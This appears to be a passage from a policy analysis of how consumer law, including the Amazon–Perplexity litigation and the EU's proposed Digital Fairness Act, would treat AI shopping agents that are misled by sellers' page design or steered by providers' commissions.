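Van Loo (2026) argues in *Consumer Agents* that these difficulties go back to the 1930s. Congress then strengthened outside help for workers, through unions, and for investors, through stockbrokers. For consumers, it mainly gave the FTC power to police sellers. Consumer law has concentrated on the buyer and the seller ever since. Van Loo thinks regulators cannot keep up by banning one practice at a time, because there are countless ways to make people pay more.

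Van Loo also wants lawmakers to consider who could help the buyer. That would mean removing obstacles for useful agents and, in some cases, requiring their providers to be loyal to the user, perhaps through a fiduciary duty like the one investment advisers have. Such a duty would address providers that take secret commissions. It would do less about the orange background, because even a loyal agent can choose poorly, so the law would also need to require competence.

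Willis's building code would change the shop rather than equip the shopper. The experiments give some support to both approaches. Better agents avoided many unwanted extras, but marketplaces can control position and badges for every agent at once. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, Bartholomew and Becher want the law to adapt before private platforms turn automated shopping into basic infrastructure.

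### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to bring an agent

An agent can help a buyer only if shops allow it to use their sites. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, alleging computer fraud because Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

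On March 9, 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, finding "strong evidence" that they had entered without authorisation after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, put the order on hold while it considered the case.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or its California equivalent, because "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" was the customer, not Perplexity (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). It also found that a ban would harm consumer choice and hold back a new technology (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity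 Ban* (2026)). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place.

The decision gives some support to the argument that misleading an agent misleads its user, because the court treated the agent's visit as the user's own. But it concerned the meaning of "access" in anti-hacking laws, so it does not settle how consumer law should treat a deceived agent.

Existing consumer law also does not require Amazon to let shopping agents use its site. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the evening of September 20 and the next day filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon relies on contract law in both disputes, and the message shown to Muse users cites the conditions they accepted as Amazon customers. As of that report, the Perplexity case had no final judgment.

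Amazon argues that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to take part, and says that Comet gives customers a much worse shopping experience. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the norms for earlier bots are a poor guide for agents, because those bots mostly harmed society, while an agent that properly acts for its user could bring large benefits. This is a good reason not to ban agents outright, but it does not answer Amazon's complaint about agents that hide their identity.

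Perplexity says Amazon's real motive is advertising. In MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, it argues that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads and that nobody can sell them extras. The claim about extras is too strong, because tested agents often accepted preselected ones. The claim about ads is also doubtful. According to the Ninth Circuit's description of Comet, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of Amazon's pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, so its model could respond to a product's position or a badge.

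If Amazon succeeds in blocking outside agents, its customers can still browse the site themselves or use Amazon's own assistant. Amazon would control both the assistant and the pages it reads, and outside agents could no longer compare Amazon's prices with those of other shops.

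## What would new consumer rules change?

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would make agent providers disclose when sellers pay them, and would ban several common tricks in web page design. It would do less to stop sellers or marketplaces from misleading agents, because its ban on manipulative design protects consumers and does not clearly cover the software that shops for them. The European Commission published the proposal on November 11, 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet, can still change it.

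The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive but keep its substance, including its rules on misleading and aggressive practices. The Act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, whereas the directive works through 27 sets of national laws. The rules that make an orange background hard to challenge would therefore remain, so any extra protection would have to come from the new chapter on digital fairness.

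### A ban on manipulative pages

Article 10 bars traders from building or running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which applies only to online platforms. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a watch brand with its own shop. A breach would be unfair in itself, so a regulator would not also have to show a lack of professional diligence.

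There may still be a gap between the Digital Services Act and the new Act for marketplaces. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act excludes practices that the old directive covers, and the Commission wants references to that directive to count as references to the new Act. But the new Act gives way to laws such as the Digital Services Act where they overlap, according to *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a German collection of expert reactions. Read literally, each law could leave a marketplace's manipulative page to the other. Parliament and the Council could fix this by adding a sentence that specifies which law takes precedence.

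Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 entries. Ten are dark patterns, including creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse.

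These entries target tricks that harm people, and only some of them work well on agents. Making it complicated to refuse is a form of obstruction, which worked on agents far more often than on people in Cuvin and colleagues' tests. In Guo and colleagues' tests, however, highlighted buttons had almost no effect on agents, and scarcity notices had inconsistent effects. An orange background resembles none of these entries.

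The Commission could itself add dark patterns to the list by delegated act, without a full new law. Under the old directive, only Parliament and the Council could change the list. In principle, the Commission could use this power to ban false badges that a shop shows only to agents. But a delegated act cannot alter the essential elements of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects disputes about where that limit lies. If Article 10 protects only people, a company could argue that a ban on practices that mislead software goes beyond the article.

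*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Commission should be able to update the whole blacklist, not just the digital entries. That could matter for doctored product photos, since a photo is not obviously part of an interface's design.

The subscription rules may help agents' users more than some of the rules on design. After a free trial, a paid contract would begin only if the consumer expressly confirmed it. If an agent carelessly accepted "$0 for first month, then $16.99/mo", its user would pay nothing unless someone confirmed the subscription later. The rule leaves out trials with a token price, such as €1, so a shop could avoid it by charging that amount. Busch regrets this omission in *Digitalregeln*.

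### Three levels of autonomy

Articles 26 and 27 cover "automated systems", which Article 3 defines as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without needing human intervention. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, the recitals (introductory notes that guide a law's interpretation) include systems under human oversight. Dots and Muse would therefore probably qualify even though they ask before paying. Dolejš cites a law firm that says the definition may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

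A chatbot that only recommends products appears to fall outside the definition, because its advice has no legal effect. The definition would then exclude many of the AI answers that send shoppers to fake stores.

Article 26 applies to any trader that offers an automated system to consumers, whether it is a retailer with its own shopping assistant or an independent provider. The trader must supply clear, accessible tools for setting what the system may do. On first use, the consumer must actively choose one of these levels:

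1. Confirm every contract the agent proposes.
2. Confirm only certain contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price.
3. Confirm nothing and let the agent conclude contracts alone.

The provider must send the consumer a lasting record of the choice, and the consumer can change that choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must give basic information about the contract, including the price and the merchant's identity.

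A user shopping for the waterproof watch might ask to confirm only purchases above $80. The agent could then buy the splash-proof watch for $75 without asking. On the first level, the user would see its price and seller before paying, but these wouldn't show that a better watch cost the same. Tang and colleagues' participants often looked only at the product their agent had selected, so users would probably miss many poor choices if the confirmation screen left out the runner-up.

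Article 27 relaxes information duties when software acts on both sides of a transaction. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by Busch for the think tank CERRE, explains why lawmakers might want this. Many existing rules assume a person is looking at a screen, so a shop cannot follow them literally when two programs exchange data. EU law also requires consumers to explicitly acknowledge a duty to pay, and it was unresolved when Busch wrote the paper whether an agent can give that acknowledgement.

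### When the agent's provider has a conflict

The strictest agent rule is Article 26(4)(b). If someone pays the provider for suggesting a purchase, or the provider has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and wait for the consumer to confirm. The recitals give sponsored suggestions as one example. William Fry's lawyers call the rule a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". It applies even if the consumer chose to give the agent full autonomy.

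Suppose a provider earns a $4 commission if its agent buys the $75 watch and nothing if it buys the $55 one. The agent could buy the $55 watch by itself, but would have to stop and disclose the commission before buying the $75 one. Providers that want to sell fully autonomous agents would therefore have a reason to charge users instead of sellers. Retailers would also find it harder to let their own assistants shop unsupervised, since they have an interest in selling their own goods.

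Whether the rule applies depends on who gets the money. A watch seller that buys a place in the top row pays the marketplace. An independent agent may then choose that watch because of its position, as most of the models in the mock shop tended to do, but the agent's provider has no conflict to disclose because it received nothing. Marketplaces must already label paid placement, but an agent can see the label and still pick the advertised watch.

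Disclosure will not always undo the influence either. A user who reads "We earn $4 if you buy this" has reason to be careful, but still doesn't know that a similar watch costs $20 less. If most purchases come with such a message, people may start approving purchases without reading it, which is the habit Meta's designers feared. The proposal would work better against paid steering if the agent also had to show the best option that earns its provider nothing.

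### Would Article 10 protect a deceived agent?

A marketplace might learn from its sales records that AI shopping agents favour orange, then give a splash-proof watch an orange background because that watch earns it a higher fee. People would barely notice the background, and nothing on the page would be false. Article 10 would apply only if the marketplace had manipulated consumers or materially distorted their economic behaviour.

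A regulator could rely on the second possibility, because a consumer who ends up with a different watch has arguably behaved differently in the market. William Fry's lawyers read the proposal as treating an agent that follows a consumer's instructions as acting for that consumer. The recitals also state that people do not waive their consumer rights by using an agent, even a fully autonomous one. A right against manipulation would give these consumers little protection if a shop could manipulate their agents instead.

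The marketplace would answer that the Commission had agents in mind, since it wrote two articles about them, but mentioned only consumers in Article 10. It could also rely on the old directive's definition of material distortion, which requires a practice to appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. If that definition carries over with the rest of the directive's substance, the result may depend on the user's autonomy setting. A user who confirms each purchase still makes a decision, and the background has left them less informed about it. But users who have chosen full autonomy make no decision about the watch, so the marketplace's argument would be strongest against the users who rely most on their agents.

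The first reading fits the proposal's purpose better, but the wording does not guarantee it. Adding "or automated systems acting for them" after "consumers" in Article 10 would settle most of the question. Lawmakers could also state that an agent's choice counts as its user's transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues note that the proposal already clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision.

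The new definition of vulnerable consumers is unlikely to help. It covers disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Using an agent does not impair the consumer's judgment, even if the agent itself has poor judgment.

A seller who uploads an orange photo has another defence. Article 10 applies to traders that design, organise or operate an interface, and a large marketplace usually does this itself. The seller's photo would probably still fall under the general rules carried over from the directive, with the same difficulties as before.

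The table shows what the proposal would probably change for purchases by agents.

| Conduct | Likely change |
|---|---|
| A seller uploads an orange photo after testing it on agents | Little or none |
| A marketplace turns a listing orange to attract agents | A possible breach of Article 10, depending on how courts read "consumers" |
| A shop falsely claims that a watch is almost sold out | A clearer ban and potentially larger fines |
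| A provider takes a commission for proposing a watch | Disclosure and confirmation before the agent buys |
| An agent accepts an unwanted free trial | No paid contract without later confirmation |

### Fines and timing

The Commission now coordinates cross-border consumer cases but cannot enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Under the proposed package, it could investigate large cases that affect consumers across the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. For a marketplace with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The power to investigate may matter as much as the fine, because proof that a company tuned a page to mislead agents is probably in its internal records.

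National authorities would handle smaller cases. In coordinated cross-border cases, each country would have to allow maximum fines of at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries affected. A seller with €2 million in sales in those countries could face a fine of €80,000, or more if national law set a higher limit. Companies based outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative inside it. This requirement should help against established foreign sellers, but would do little against someone who plans to close a fake shop within days.

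The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls that period short, given how many websites would need redesigning, but it may be slow for agents. A timetable cited in *Digitalregeln* has the Act fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Some estimates in CERRE's paper have agents handling 10% to 20% of online purchases by the same year. Companies will have replaced the models in today's experiments several times by then, so a rule aimed at one weakness, such as a preference for orange, could be out of date before it applied.

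### Supporters and critics

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) supported the plan the day before its publication. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, BEUC welcomes clear limits on practices such as "low stock" warnings that pressure buyers. It cites a 2022 Commission study in which 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers had at least one dark pattern. The law already prohibits many of these patterns, which suggests that making fines quicker to impose could achieve more than adding another general principle.

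Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), also welcomes the blacklist but thinks the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Companies would mostly have to let users turn off addictive features such as autoplay. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features off by default.

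Domínguez de Olazábal compares this approach to cookie banners, which turned a legal protection into annoying clicks. The analysis leaves the agent rules for separate treatment, but the same worry applies to them. Article 26 relies on people choosing sensible settings and reading confirmations, and people use agents largely to avoid that work. Article 29 offers some protection by prohibiting any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules. A provider that made full autonomy a bright button and hid the other two levels in a menu could breach Article 29.

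EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a statement from the retail associations EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe, argues that the proposal would burden honest shops with complex duties while they compete with foreign sellers who ignore existing rules. The associations want better enforcement instead, citing their own 2024 study, which found current law largely adequate for dark patterns. Their argument is good for false scarcity claims, which were already illegal, but weaker for pages tuned to agents, because stronger enforcement cannot settle whether the law covers those pages.

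The Commission estimates that the package could prevent up to €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, or about €30 per EU resident. The estimate includes the value of lost time and covers areas from subscriptions to video games, so it is a poor guide to how much people who use shopping agents would benefit.

Busch is the most positive about the agent rules. Before the proposal appeared, CERRE's *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law* called shopping by agents the blind spot of the political debate. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch calls the Act the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years and its agent rules particularly important. The Commission's impact assessment draws on his research, and Dolejš reports that he expects the disclosure duty to stop agents from becoming "double agents". But Busch's July paper also warned that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns and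 gives their agents no equivalent protection. Article 26 covers agents that serve interests other than the consumer's, but it does not protect an agent that serves the consumer and reads a misleading page.

### What other rules would catch

Lawmakers have other options, and each would catch different conduct. The table compares four of them with the current proposal.

| Rule | Seller's photo tuned to sway agents | False badge shown only to agents | Provider paid to favour a seller | Agent that favours the top row |
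|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | No |
| Loyalty duty for providers | No | No | Yes | Only if it also requires competence |
| Mandatory audits of agents | Indirectly, by making agents harder to sway | No | Only if the audit checks payments | Yes |
| Ban on showing agents different offers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Seller duty not to mislead agents | Yes, if a regulator can prove the aim | Yes | No | No |

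**Loyalty duties.** The fiduciary duty Van Loo proposes for the US would go further than Article 26. A provider that disclosed its $4 commission and got the user's approval would satisfy Article 26, but a strict duty of loyalty could still prohibit it from recommending the worse watch. Under the CMA's guidance in the UK, an agent that compares deals should already disclose its links with suppliers. The EU proposal would also require the agent to stop and ask the user.

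**Mandatory audits.** A regulator could require providers to test their agents for position effects and other biases before release and after each major update. This is the only option in the table that directly targets an agent's own weaknesses. The rule would need a pass mark, such as a maximum buyer's loss on a standard set of pages. Otherwise, providers could comply by publishing bad results. A report that a popular agent favours orange backgrounds would help sellers exploit it, so a regulator might publish overall scores and give the details only to the provider.

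**Equal offers.** A rule could require shops to show agents the same prices, claims and badges they show people. It should not cover layout, because a plain page with listings of equal size could help agents choose better. The Act's Article 13 on personalised pricing is much narrower, prohibiting harmful pricing based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Under Article 13, a seller's agent could apparently still infer from a conversation that an ordinary adult can afford $300 headphones, as in Alavi and Nozari's experiment, and charge that buyer more.

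**Seller duties.** DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (May 2026) would extend the old directive's concept of professional diligence so that exploiting "digital asymmetry" would breach it. That fits a seller who knows which background sways an agent when the buyer does not. However, the brief defines the practices it covers by what "the citizen-consumer is confronted with online", and a buyer who delegates a purchase may never open the page. The definition would need the same added wording about automated systems as Article 10.

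A duty on sellers would have to allow honest testing. It could do so by prohibiting only edits that a seller knows will draw agents to a worse product without giving them relevant information. Regulators would need the seller's test records to enforce this duty, so they would probably catch large companies more often than small ones.

CERRE's paper suggests building legal duties into the protocols that agents use to shop, which it calls "compliance by protocol". For example, a protocol could require shops to mark paid placement in a standard data field. This would probably affect agents' choices, since badges influenced the models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop more in a data list than on a page. For the same reason, false endorsements could become more profitable if nobody checked the endorsements in such a field.

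None of these rules alone settles who pays when an agent buys the wrong watch. CERRE's paper warns that existing law gives little guidance on dividing such losses among the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller. If providers had to cover losses from weaknesses they knew about and had not fixed, they would have a financial reason to find the orange-background problem before sellers did.
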